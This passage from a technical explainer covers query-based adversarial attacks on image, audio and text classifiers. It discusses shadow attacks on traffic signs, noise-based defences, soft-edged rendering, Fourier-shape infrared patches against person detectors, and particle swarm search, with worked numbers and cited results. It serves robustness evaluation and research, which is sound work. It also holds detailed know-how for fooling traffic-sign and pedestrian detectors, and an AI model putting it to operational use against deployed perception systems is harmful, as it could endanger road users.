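Changing light is harder to deal with because it may not behave like independent noise. If a cloud lowers the true-class score by 0.001 between the first and second query of each pair, a central difference with *h* = 0.0001 is off by 5. If the light keeps fading and the attacker always measures in the same order, every estimate is off in the same direction, so averaging more of them doesn't remove the error. Alternating the order cancels the error from a steady drift, but not from an irregular one.

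The sun's movement can change a classifier's output within minutes, even in clear weather. Zhong and colleagues simulated how the shadow of a fixed object moves across a German "speed limit 30" sign in the morning. The classifier's output changed from correct to "speed limit 80" at 8:28:07, to "speed limit 20" two minutes later, and back to correct after 8:30:52. A search that measured its candidates outdoors over those three minutes would be comparing scores taken under different shadows. This is a good reason to search on rendered images and use the real scene only to check the result.

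### Adding noise as a defence

A model's owner can deliberately add noise to disrupt an attacker's gradient estimates. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes several such defences, and one of the simplest is Random Noise Defense. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) analyses it and tests it on digital attacks, where the parameters are pixel values between 0 and 1. For every query *x*, the system draws fresh Gaussian noise *v* and returns the scores for *x* + ν*v*. With ν = 0.02, a typical pixel shifts by about 5 levels out of 255.

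Their theory rests on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step, ν/*h*. Under a Lipschitz condition on the loss, they prove that the number of queries an attacker needs to reach a nearly flat point is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\nu}{h} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right)^2.$$

This bound is about 6 times higher than with no noise when ν = *h*, and about 860 times higher when ν = 20*h*. For random search, the bound on the probability that noise reverses a comparison between two candidates also rises with ν, and it falls as the attacker's steps get larger.

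Fu and colleagues object that the argument needs lower bounds, but these are upper bounds. An upper bound gives a number of queries guaranteed to be enough, whereas a defender needs to know the minimum an attacker must make. Fu and colleagues also consider the smoothness assumptions too restrictive in practice. The theory therefore explains why the ratio should matter but doesn't guarantee any protection, so the evidence that the defence works comes from experiments.

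In those experiments, attacks failed more often as ν/*h* rose, but the attacker can lower this ratio by increasing *h*. Qin and colleagues found that NES, an attack based on random-direction gradient estimates, almost never failed against a CIFAR-10 classifier when ν and *h* were both 0.01. On ImageNet, however, raising *h* from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

The attacker can also submit each image several times and average the scores. Qin and colleagues tested this with ν = 0.02 and a fixed budget of 10,000 queries per image. They used two methods that estimate gradients, NES and Bandit (both with *h* = 0.001), and two direct searches, Square Attack and ECO.

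| Failure rate of the attack | CIFAR-10, no averaging | CIFAR-10, average of 10 | ImageNet, no averaging | ImageNet, average of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| Square Attack | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

Averaging ten scores leaves an attack with about a tenth as many steps. Averaging was clearly worthwhile for Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the improvements, but not for NES on ImageNet. Even with ten times the budget, NES failed on 34.2% of the CIFAR-10 images and 69.1% of the ImageNet ones.

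Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has only a limited effect, partly because their bound includes a term, dependent on ν and *h*, that remains however many scores the attacker averages. That term may come from the proof method. With unlimited repeats, the random noise cancels completely and the attacker sees the exact values of a smoothed loss, whose gradients are easier to estimate than the original's.

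The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In one comparison, noise with ν = 0.02 reduced it from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet.

Later tests confirm that the protection depends heavily on the type of attack. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, allowed 1,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image and set ν to 0.01. When attacks could change each pixel only by a limited amount, the noise cut Bandit's success rate from 98.0% to 41.5%, but Square Attack's only from 99.4% to 80.5%. It gave no protection against BruSLeAttack, which searches for a small set of pixels to replace outright and succeeded on 79.8% of images without the noise and 82.9% with it.

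BruSLeAttack is the closest of these to a physical attack with on-off parameters, since it either replaces each pixel or leaves it alone. A large, all-or-nothing change probably moves the score by much more than the noise does. A shadow that removes more than half of a sign's lightness may do the same, though neither team tested physical perturbations.

Fu and colleagues got a more favourable result on ImageNet. With ν = 0.02, one classifier labelled 53.3% of images correctly after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, against 1.6% without the defence. They then tried three modified versions of the attack, including one that occasionally accepts a worse candidate, and none brought the accuracy below 53.1%. But none of the three averaged repeated queries, which is the obvious way to counter random noise. Averaging had roughly halved Square Attack's failure rate in Qin and colleagues' ImageNet test.

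### What a failed gradient attack shows about robustness

A gradient attack can thus fail for reasons that have little to do with how many adversarial inputs exist. Uesato and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let *L* be the model's average loss when every image carries the worst perturbation allowed, and $\hat L$ the average loss under the perturbations that a particular attack finds. They call the gap between the two the model's obscurity to that attack:

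$$\text{obscurity} = L - \hat L.$$

An evaluation measures only $\hat L$, which can't be higher than $L$. A good result may therefore be due to a robust model or to high obscurity, and we can't tell which from $\hat L$ alone.

To see how large the gap can be, they retested defences that had done well in earlier evaluations, using attacks suited to each. They used SPSA on the defences that block exact gradients. For the two whose gradients were available, they used exact gradients through the whole system, averaged over any random choices the defence made.

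| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original type of evaluation | Accuracy under the better-suited attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves images towards the training data) | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% |

A fifth defence, adversarial training, held up. It trains the model on adversarial images, and it left 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against exact gradients and 51% against SPSA. SPSA succeeded and exact gradients failed on only 0.2% of the images. Uesato and colleagues call this far from conclusive, but it makes the 47% more credible, because a second attack with different weaknesses found almost nothing new. A failed attack is better evidence of robustness when there is good reason to think it would have found any adversarial input that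 existed.

SPSA also estimates gradients, and it was the strong attack in that study. With shadows, however, ZOO's gradient estimates broke down, while a particle swarm found an adversarial shadow for more than 90% of the test images in both of Zhong and colleagues' datasets. A tester who had tried only ZOO could easily have wrongly concluded from the zero gradients that shadows don't affect the model.

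More recent defences have repeated this pattern by altering the model's outputs. One, AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), keeps the predicted label but changes the scores so that, over short intervals, the loss appears to rise when it is falling. Fu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with Square Attack. One classifier kept 79.9% accuracy under the standard attack, but only 17.5% when the attack switched between lowering and raising the apparent loss each time it got stuck. With a second version of AAA, designed to resist such reversals, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

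Because AAA never changes the label, any image that fools the bare model also fools the defended one. The standard attack left the bare model with 3.1% accuracy, so the defended model's worst-case accuracy can't be above 3.1%. The remaining 77 points of the 79.9% measure how well the defence hides adversarial images. That can still be useful against an outsider with a limited number of queries, which is the attacker these defences target, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to know whether the model makes the errors.

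Javeri and colleagues' own defence also keeps the label and distorts the scores, but it uses a fixed bias that averaging can't remove. They report that the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.1% of ImageNet images. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% against the same model, so the adaptive attacks were no harder a test than the standard one. One adaptive attack averaged ten queries at a time, which mostly wastes queries when the defence returns the same answer each time.

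A tester can try every setting of a perturbation that has few discrete parameters, such as a shadow. Pixel attacks don't allow this check because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, nobody can compute the worst case over all small changes to an image. For a 32-by-32 image, allowing shadow corners only on every fourth row and column cuts the two-day search described earlier to 41,664 shadows and 42 seconds. Finding no error among them would show that the model withstands all of those shadows under that renderer, while a single error would show that the gradient attack had missed something.

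## Smoothing discrete choices so that gradients work again

The shadow's score changes in jumps, and smoothing them out is one way to get usable gradients. An attacker can do this in the renderer by giving the shadow a soft edge, or in the search by switching each grid cell on at random and adjusting the probabilities. A soft edge mainly helps an attacker who has the model's weights, while adjusting the probabilities requires only scores.

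### A shadow with a soft edge

By the chain rule, the gradient for a corner coordinate *p* is a sum over pixels of two factors multiplied together:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial J}{\partial L'_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\partial L'_{ij}}{\partial p}.$$

The first factor, the effect of a pixel's lightness on the loss, comes from the model. The second, the effect of the corner on the pixel's lightness, comes from the renderer. With a hard inside-or-outside test, the second factor is zero unless an edge lies exactly on a pixel's centre, where it is undefined. The model's weights are therefore not enough on their own, because software that computes exact gradients will return zero for every corner. *Stochastic Gradient Estimation for Higher-order Differentiable Rendering* (2024) describes the same problem in 3D graphics, where differentiating straight through a discontinuity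 gives wrong gradients.

Differentiable renderers replace the test with a smooth function of distance. Let *d* be the signed distance from a pixel's centre to the triangle's boundary, positive inside and negative outside. *GenDR* (2022), a general framework for such renderers, divides *d* by a width τ and passes the result through an S-shaped function, often the logistic sigmoid:

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/\tau}}.$$

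The coverage *m* is close to 1 deep inside the triangle, ½ on the edge and close to 0 far outside. The shadow renderer would set $L' = L\,(1 - (1-k)\,m)$, which gives *kL* in full shadow and *L* in full light. *Soft Rasterizer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses the squared distance instead, and its soft shape also converges to the exact triangle as the width shrinks to zero.

The table shows a pixel of lightness 80 that lies one pixel outside the edge, with *k* = 0.43. The hard renderer would leave it at 80.

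| Width τ (pixels) | Lightness of the pixel | Change per pixel that the edge moves outwards | Size of the blurred band (10% to 90% coverage) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 pixels |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | −0.02 | 0.4 pixels |
| 1 | 67.7 | −9.0 | 4.4 pixels |
| 5 | 59.5 | −2.3 | 22 pixels |

At τ = 0.1 the image is almost identical to the hard one, but this pixel contributes almost nothing to the gradient. A pixel exactly on the edge has a slope of −114, so the gradient is still a mix of near-zero values and spikes. At τ = 5 many more pixels contribute, but the blur would cover two-thirds of the width of a 32-pixel image. A blurred shape that fools the model may also stop working once it is turned into a hard-edged triangle.

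*A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs* (2024), which reconstructs 3D objects from images, found the same trade-off. Narrowing the soft band made the gradients noisier but reduced systematic error. With an older method, extreme gradients caused steps so large that parts of the object never recovered.

A common compromise is to start with a wide edge and narrow it during the search. Staines and Barber recommend this for smoothed objectives in general in *Variational Optimization* (2012), and in one experiment they cut the variance of their smoothing distribution by 10% at every iteration. Shrinking τ at the same rate would take it from 5 pixels to 0.1 in about 37 steps. *Differentiable Rendering with Perturbed Optimizers* (2021) warns that smoothing parameters can be hard to set. Whatever the schedule, a tester should score the final shape with the hard renderer.

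None of this supplies the first factor in the chain rule. An attacker without the weights could take it from a substitute model, but substitute-model attacks did far worse than ZOO in Chen and colleagues' tests. Alternatively, the attacker could submit soft-edged images and take central differences, but the step must still be large enough to change the stored image. Even at τ = 1, a step of 0.0001 pixels changes the lightness in the table by only 0.0009, which is lost when pixel values are rounded to save the image.

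### Fourier shapes against infrared detectors

Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, used a differentiable renderer to search for the outline of a cold patch that makes a detector miss a person in a thermal image. Colour is no use in thermal images, so a physical attack has to rely on shape. Some earlier attacks built the patch from a grid of pixels, which allows gradients but needs extra penalties to keep the patch in one piece. Others drew a smooth curve through movable points, but used a renderer that gave no gradients.

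They describe the outline as a Fourier series, a sum of rotating arrows in the complex plane:

$$F(t) = \sum_{k=-K}^{K} c_k\, e^{ikt}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 2\pi.$$

The real part of *F(t)* is the horizontal position and the imaginary part is the vertical position. As *t* runs from 0 to 2π, the point always traces a closed curve. The coefficient $c_0$ sets the curve's centre, $c_1$ and $c_{-1}$ make an ellipse, and the others add finer detail. The default, *K* = 6, gives 13 complex coefficients (26 real numbers).

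Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, had already used the gradients of seven image classifiers to produce such outlines, as plain silhouettes, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With *K* above 20, each classifier assigned about 90% or more of the silhouettes to the intended class.

To turn the curve into pixels, both teams compute a winding number, which counts how many times the curve goes round a given pixel. For an anticlockwise curve that doesn't cross itself, this is 1 inside and 0 outside. An exact winding number jumps at the outline just as the Boolean test does, so its gradient would also be zero on either side. But the winding number is an integral along the curve, and approximating it by a sum over a finite number of points makes the change at the outline gradual.

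A circle shows how this works. Suppose its radius is *r*, the sum uses *N* evenly spaced points, and a pixel lies at distance ρ from the centre in a direction halfway between two of them. The sum then comes to

$$\frac{1}{1 + (\rho/r)^N},$$

which close to the edge is nearly a sigmoid with a width of *r/N*. Yong and colleagues' example code uses 1,000 points and a mask of 200 by 200 pixels. For a circle with a radius of 60 pixels, the soft edge is then only about 0.06 pixels wide. The optimised mask is thus very close to the final hard shape, but each gradient depends on the relatively few pixels close to the outline.

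The loss sums three terms: the detector's confidence in every box it proposes for the person, the area of the patch, and a penalty on strong high-frequency coefficients, which make the outline spiky. Adam minimises the loss over at most 1,000 steps, using gradients back-propagated through the detector and the renderer to the coefficients.

The main comparison used about 120 pedestrians that the YOLOv3 detector found with the highest confidence. An attack succeeds when it pushes the confidence below a threshold, so a lower threshold is a harder test. One competing method, UAP, evolves a population of 60 smooth outlines using only the detector's outputs. It succeeded about 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 but only about 10% at 0.6. The Fourier shapes outperformed UAP and two gradient-based methods at every threshold.

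Yong and colleagues attribute UAP's weakness to inefficient black-box search, but the Fourier attack had access to the detector's gradients and UAP did not. The two attacks also use different shapes, so the optimiser alone can't explain the gap. The two other gradient-based attacks are fairer comparisons in terms of access, but they ran for 100 and 500 rounds. The comparison did not include particle swarm optimisation, although some infrared attacks use it. A swarm or evolutionary search over the same 26 numbers would show how much of the advantage comes from the shape and how much from the gradients.

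The unequal access matters less in a robustness test, since a detector's owner has the weights. The choice of threshold still matters a great deal. In a physical trial, a person carrying the patch walked towards the camera from 45 metres to 15:

| Distance | Attack success, threshold 0.5 | Attack success, threshold 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35–45 m | 100% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 4% |

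The patch usually lowered the detector's confidence at a distance, but it seldom removed the detection altogether.

### Probabilities in place of switches

A grid cell that must be either on or off has no edge to soften. An attacker can instead give each cell *i* a probability $\theta_i$ of being on, draw whole patterns *z* at random, and minimise the expected loss:

$$E(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \theta}\big[J(z)\big].$$

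Every pattern the attacker submits is still discrete, and only the probabilities vary continuously. Silva and White (2024), in *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?*, show that this doesn't change the best achievable loss, because an average can't be lower than the loss of the best pattern, and probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 can select that pattern every time. They also point to an extension for categorical parameters. A sticker would have one probability each for red, white and black, and the method would average the losses these colours produce instead of the arbitrary numbers that encode them.

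To get the gradient, write the expected loss as a sum over patterns, $\sum_z p_\theta(z)\,J(z)$. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the derivative of $p_\theta$ equals $p_\theta$ times the derivative of its logarithm. Hence

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\theta}\left[J(z)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta_i}\right], \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta_i} = \begin{cases} 1/\theta_i & \text{if cell } i \text{ is on,}\\ -1/(1-\theta_i) & \text{if it is off.}\end{cases}$$

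This is the score-function gradient. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys it as one of three general strategies. "Score" here means the derivative of a log-probability, not the model's confidence score. The formula uses the value of *J* but not its derivative, so queries are enough. The attacker draws some patterns, submits them, multiplies each loss by its weight and takes the average. This is the same REINFORCE estimator that Qiu and colleagues connected to random directions, with on-off draws in place of Gaussian ones.

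The two-cell example, in which only switching on both cells fools the model, shows what this adds. With both probabilities at ½, all four patterns are equally likely:

| First cell | Second cell | Loss | Weight for the first cell | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | 0.80 | −2 | −1.60 |
| on | off | 0.82 | +2 | +1.64 |
| off | on | 0.83 | −2 | −1.66 |
| on | on | 0.30 | +2 | +0.60 |

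The last column averages −0.255, so raising the first cell's probability lowers the expected loss. The derivative for the second cell is −0.245, so raising its probability also lowers the loss. Flipping the cells one at a time from the starting point had suggested leaving both off. With probabilities, the attacker can detect the interaction because each cell is on half the time while the attacker measures the other.

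This depends on where the search starts. The first cell's derivative is $0.02 - 0.55\,\theta_2$, which is positive whenever the second cell's probability is below about 0.036. If a perturbation may use only 16 of 1,024 cells, the natural starting probability is 1/64, or about 0.016. The derivative would then be about +0.011, and gradient descent would turn the first cell off. More queries wouldn't help, because this is the derivative's true value and not a noisy estimate.

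Silva and White call a related problem "unwanted generalization" between solutions. Many patterns share the same probabilities, so a bad pattern with the first cell on lowers that cell's probability of being on, which also makes the good pattern less likely. In one of their counterexamples, the method can find the best pattern only if that pattern's loss falls exponentially towards minus infinity as switches are added. A confidence score can't go below 0, so it would not meet that condition on a large grid.

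### Noisy estimates and the final choice

An attacker usually tests a small random sample of patterns, so the estimates are noisy. In the two-cell example, a single draw gives an estimate between −1.66 and +1.64, with a standard deviation of 1.42. Subtracting a baseline helps here, as it does for random directions. With the mean loss of 0.6875 as the baseline, the average estimate is still −0.255, but the standard deviation falls to 0.37. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 then takes about 54 queries instead of about 810. The attacker doesn't know the true mean but can use the average loss of the other draws in the same batch instead. With only two cells, testing all four patterns would be simpler.

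Larger grids produce more noise. According to *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014), the estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of independent random variables in the objective, because the estimate for one variable also picks up the random effects of the others. Small probabilities also add noise, since a cell with θ = 1/64 is rarely on but has a weight of 64 when it is.

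In Silva and White's experiments, these sampling methods performed well on small problems. On larger ones, such as choosing which weights to remove from an image classifier, they did much worse than methods that start with a continuous version of the problem and gradually make it discrete. Even 100 samples per step did not close the gap. The continuous methods used the gradient of the loss, so the two groups also had different information.

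At the end of the search, the attacker needs one definite pattern. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 is safe if all are close to those values, but otherwise it can produce a bad pattern. Suppose the two-cell search stops with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.45. The expected loss is 0.61, but rounding switches on only the first cell, and that pattern has a loss of 0.82, slightly worse than no perturbation. Ten random draws from the same probabilities would have about a 99% chance of including the successful pattern. The attacker can also keep the best pattern submitted so far. With a soft renderer, the attacker can't do this, because the hardened shape is a new image that still has to be tested.

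### Gradient estimates between words

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, tried another approach on text classifiers, where the attacker replaces words. Words are discrete, but an embedding represents each one as a list of numbers, with similar words close together. Their DiscreteZOO attack estimates a direction in this continuous space and then returns to a real word:

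1. Replace the current word with some of its neighbours in turn, up to 25 of them, and query the model each time.
2. Divide each change in the objective by the distance to that neighbour, which gives a slope in the neighbour's direction.
3. Average the directions, weighted by their slopes, and move the word's embedding along the result.
4. Snap to the nearest existing word, unless this makes the objective worse.

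If a neighbour in step 1 already changes the label, the attack accepts it and stops. The table gives some of the movie-review results. In the constrained test, replacements had to stay very close to the original in meaning and keep its part of speech.

| Method | Success, unconstrained | Mean queries | Success, constrained | Mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiscreteZOO | 97.9% | 119 | 20.4% | 33 |
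| Particle swarm | 100% | 4,010 | 22.0% | 2,456 |
| Greedy search | 100% | 1,112 | 20.6% | 35 |
| Repeated random replacement | 98.7% | 16 | 17.3% | 15 |

In the unconstrained test, DiscreteZOO used about 1/34 as many queries as the swarm and succeeded nearly as often. But random replacement used far fewer queries than DiscreteZOO, so the estimated gradients can't explain much of the reduction. Random replacement had more freedom, however, because it could change the same word repeatedly, and it altered 37.5% of the words, compared with 17.8% for DiscreteZOO and 10.5% for the swarm.

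Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark was too easy and its constraints too strict to compare search methods. Under the meaning constraint, the average word had only 0.72 permitted neighbours, so there was almost nothing to search. Their result doesn't show whether estimated directions help on a harder discrete problem. The method also needs a useful distance between choices, and a single on-off cell has none because it can only switch to the opposite state.

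## Particle swarm search and the shadow attack

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) does not estimate gradients, so it avoids the problems with estimated ones. It moves a population of candidates, called particles, through the space of attack parameters. It uses the model's scores only to choose which positions to store and steer the particles back towards.

### From a bird simulation to an optimiser

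*Particle Swarm Optimization* (Kennedy and Eberhart, 1995) introduced the method, which grew out of an attempt to simulate a flock of birds. In the first version, each simulated bird copied the velocity of its nearest neighbour, and the program added random changes, called "craziness", because the flock otherwise settled on a single direction. In the next version, the birds searched for a point that represented food in a cornfield. Each bird kept a record of the best position it had visited, and all of them could use the best position any bird had found.

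Kennedy and Eberhart then removed parts of the program to see which were necessary. The search worked just as well without craziness, and slightly faster without the copying of neighbours. Both kinds of memory were necessary, and so was momentum, since a version without it was poor at finding the global optimum. They also tried pulling each particle towards the midpoint between its own best position and the group's, but that swarm tended to converge on the midpoint whether or not it was an optimum.

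One of their first tests had about twice as many parameters as the shadow problem. They used a swarm of 20 particles to set the 13 weights of a tiny neural network, which took 30.7 iterations on average, or about 610 evaluations.

### One step of one particle

Each particle has a position *p* (a full set of attack parameters), a velocity *v* and a personal best *b*, the best position it has visited. The swarm shares a group best *g*. In every iteration, each coordinate of each particle changes according to

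$$v \leftarrow \omega v + r_1\,(b - p) + r_2\,(g - p), \qquad p \leftarrow p + v.$$

The inertia weight ω sets how much of the old velocity is kept. The random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ scale the pulls towards the personal best and the group best, and the program draws them again for every coordinate at every step.

Suppose one corner of a shadow is at column 12 and moving right at 2 columns per step. The particle's personal best has this corner at column 10, and the group best has it at column 20. With an inertia weight of 0.9 and pulls of 0.8 and 0.7,

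$$v = 0.9 \times 2 + 0.8 \times (10 - 12) + 0.7 \times (20 - 12) = 1.8 - 1.6 + 5.6 = 5.8.$$

The corner moves to 17.8. A renderer that rounds would draw it at column 18, but the particle can keep the unrounded value for its next step.

Now suppose the new triangle scores worse than both remembered positions, and the next pulls are 0.6 and 1.1. The velocity becomes 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.6 × (10 − 17.8) + 1.1 × (20 − 17.8) = 2.96. This moves the corner to 20.76, drawn at column 21, just past the group best. Kennedy and Eberhart thought much of the method's success came from this overshooting, which makes particles test positions beyond the best ones known.

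The 1995 formula had no inertia weight (equivalent to ω = 1), and each pull ranged from 0 to 2. According to an overview by Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell (2007), *Particle swarm optimization*, a particle's speed can grow without limit with those values, so early programs had to cap it. Shi and Eberhart added the inertia weight in 1998. A common choice is to start it at about 0.9, so that particles range widely, and lower it to about 0.4, so that they settle. Another is to keep it at about 0.73 and draw each pull from between 0 and about 1.5. Swarms of 20 to 50 particles are common.

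### Why only the order of the scores matters

This procedure uses the scores only to check whether a particle's new position is better than its personal best and the group best. The update doesn't depend on the size of the difference, so a jump in the score at a pixel boundary isn't magnified as it is in a central difference, which divides the jump by a tiny step.

Any change to the loss that preserves the order of the candidates therefore leaves the search unchanged. *Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms* (2010) notes that this holds for all comparison-based methods. Given the same random numbers, a swarm that minimises the logarithm of the true-class score submits exactly the same triangles as one that minimises the score itself. ZOO, by contrast, depended heavily on the logarithms in its loss.

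The choice of loss still matters if it changes the order of the candidates. For example, the classifier might score the true class 0.40 and its nearest rival 0.20 under one triangle, and 0.45 and 0.44 under another. Minimising the true-class score favours the first triangle, but minimising the margin favours the second, which is much closer to an error. When scores are combined over transformed images, averaging their logarithms can also rank two candidates differently from averaging the scores themselves.

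### Crossing flat regions

Gradient estimates are zero for a triangle that lies entirely off the sign, but a particle there can still move because its velocity depends on the best positions found so far, not on the local slope. If one corner is at rest in column 3, where its personal best also is, and the group best is in column 20, a pull of 0.7 toward the group best moves the corner almost 12 columns in one step.

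This requires at least one particle to have found a triangle that lowers the score. Suppose one random triangle in ten darkens enough of the sign to do so. A single starting point then has a 90% chance of landing in the flat region, but the chance that all 30 particles land there is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

If all the particles start there, their scores tie and the group best is arbitrary. The particles then move back and forth between their own starting points and that arbitrary position, which still tests new triangles but without guidance. A swarm is therefore good at drawing the other particles toward an adversarial setting once one particle has found it, but it has no special way of finding the first one when such settings are very rare.

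### Converging too early

The shared group best can also pull the whole swarm to a mediocre position. In Kennedy and Eberhart's simulations, a strong pull towards the group best made the swarm rush towards local minima, while a strong pull towards personal bests left isolated particles wandering. They found that roughly equal pulls worked best. A common alternative replaces the group best with the best position found by each particle and its two neighbours in a ring. Poli and colleagues describe this version as slower but less likely to get stuck in local optima.

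A swarm can even stop where there is no optimum. Suppose a single particle is at position 100 on a smooth bowl whose lowest point is at 0, a problem gradient descent would solve easily. The particle is moving left at 2 units per step, with an inertia weight of 0.9. Each new position is the best so far, so the personal best and group best are always where the particle is, and both pulls are zero. Only inertia moves the particle, and each step is a tenth shorter than the last. The remaining steps add up to 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 18, so the particle never gets past 82.

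Lehre and Witt (2011) proved in *Finite First Hitting Time versus Stochastic Convergence in Particle Swarm Optimisation* that a single particle needs infinite expected time to reach the optimum of such a bowl, and extended the result to two particles under particular starting conditions. *Explanation of Stagnation at Points that are not Local Optima* (2015) gives conditions under which a converging swarm almost surely ends at a point that is not a local optimum. Experiments in *Particles Prefer Walking Along the Axes* (2013) also sometimes showed this kind of stagnation.

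Premature convergence isn't inevitable. *PSO Facing Non-Separable and Ill-Conditioned Problems* reports none on any of its test functions. PSO did very well when each coordinate could be improved separately, but its performance collapsed when the same functions were rotated so that the coordinates interacted. When the rotated functions were also much steeper in some directions than in others, an evolution strategy (a search that repeatedly samples around its best candidates) was faster by orders of magnitude. This happens because PSO draws its random pulls separately for each coordinate, which favours movement along the axes.

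The corners of a triangular shadow interact, because shifting one edge without tilting it means moving two corners together. With only six coordinates, this interaction may hurt the search only slightly, but no one has measured its effect for shadows.

Rounding can also waste queries. Once the corners of all the particles round to the same pixels, every particle produces the same triangle. Without noise, the remaining queries then return a score the attacker already has.

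### Earlier swarms against image and audio models

Researchers used particle swarm search in digital attacks with far more parameters before anyone applied it to shadows. *They Might Not Be Giants* (Mosli, Wright and colleagues, 2019) presented AdversarialPSO, in which each particle is a complete altered image. The velocity sets only the direction in which each pixel value moves. A separate step size sets the distance, and it doubles after five rounds without improvement. The attack also mutates particles at random and, after fooling the model, removes unnecessary changes.

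The table compares its untargeted results with those of ZOO. The size of the change is the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

| | Success, AdversarialPSO | Success, ZOO | Mean queries, AdversarialPSO | Mean queries, ZOO (calculated) | Size of change, AdversarialPSO | Size of change, ZOO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 96.3% | 100% | 593 | 384,000 | 4.14 | 1.50 |
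| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 100% | 1,224 | 128,000 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet | 82.0% | 88.9% | 2,833 | 1,280,000 | 3.83 | 1.20 |

The difference in queries is very large, but it doesn't cleanly compare the search methods. Mosli and colleagues didn't rerun ZOO. They calculated its queries from published iteration counts, and their ImageNet figure is more than three times the 384,000 that 1,500 iterations would take at two queries per pixel value. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they give ZOO the same number of queries for targeted and untargeted attacks, which suggests that they counted whole runs, not queries up to the first success. ZOO also uses queries to make the change smaller, and its changes were between about a seventh and a third the size of the swarm's. In targeted attacks, the swarm succeeded about 72% of the time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, against 98.9% and 96.8% for ZOO.

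Their test of swarm size is more directly useful. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, without the extra heuristics, 10 particles succeeded on 63% of the images with an average of 215 queries. The success rate rose to 90% with 50 particles, which averaged 912 queries, and to 96% with 100 particles, which averaged 1,618. Going from 50 to 100 particles therefore added 6 percentage points of success but required about 700 more queries per image.

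Du, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *SirenAttack*, used swarms to add noise to audio recordings so that a classifier would output a chosen word instead of the one spoken. Their black-box version had 25 particles, used a margin loss and lowered the inertia weight from 0.9 to 0.1 during each run. Each run carried its best particle over to the next. On a dataset of short spoken commands, the targeted attack succeeded 83.6% to 95.3% of the time across seven models. With up to 30 iterations per run and 300 runs, the settings allowed up to 225,000 queries per recording. The white-box version combined swarm search with exact gradients, switching to gradients after the swarm had found a rough solution.

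### The shadow attack's particles and scores

In Zhong and colleagues' shadow attack, the swarm has a much smaller problem to solve. Each particle is a triangle, and its position is the six coordinates of its corners. In each iteration, the program scores every triangle by the model's confidence in the true class, updates the personal bests and the group best, and moves the particles. All particles share one group best, which makes PSO faster but more likely to settle on a local optimum. The search ends at the first misclassification or at an iteration limit, and it can restart with new particles after a failure.

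Zhong and colleagues released their code, but they don't give the swarm size, the inertia weight or the strength of the pulls in the paper. They also don't explain there how fractional positions become whole-number corners. Rounding, as in the worked step, is the simplest way.

For real signs, the swarm minimises the average over eleven images that expectation over transformation (EOT) requires, so a swarm of 30 would submit 330 images per iteration. Once the model starts to misclassify the sign, a second search makes the wrong label more stable across the transformations.

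The noise in this average can misdirect the search, because the swarm stores each particle's best score. In the earlier example, a spread of 0.1 among the ten transformed copies gave the average a standard deviation of about 0.029. Suppose 30 triangles all have a true average of 0.60, and the attacker draws new transformations for each. The lowest score will be about 0.54, and the triangle that received it will remain the group best until another scores lower, although it is no better than the other 29.

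Poli and colleagues describe one experiment in which PSO stayed effective when researchers added random noise to the objective. In another, a version that evaluated the same candidates several times and pooled the results did considerably better than standard PSO. In the shadow attack, an attacker could re-score the group best on new transformations every few iterations, using eleven queries each time.

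### Results on digital images

Zhong and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets of traffic signs, with one classifier for each. LISA contains US signs, and they used its 16 most common classes. GTSRB contains 43 classes of German signs. They removed images in which the sign was already dark or in shadow, so the results apply to well-lit signs.

With *k* = 0.43, the average measured in real shadows, the attack succeeded on 98.23% of the LISA images and 90.47% of the GTSRB images. Successful attacks took about 91 and 127 queries on average. These rates include images that the model got wrong without any shadow, but those can't have added much, because the two classifiers were 99.63% and 99.00% accurate on unaltered images.

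Fainter shadows, with *k* closer to 1, made the attack harder:

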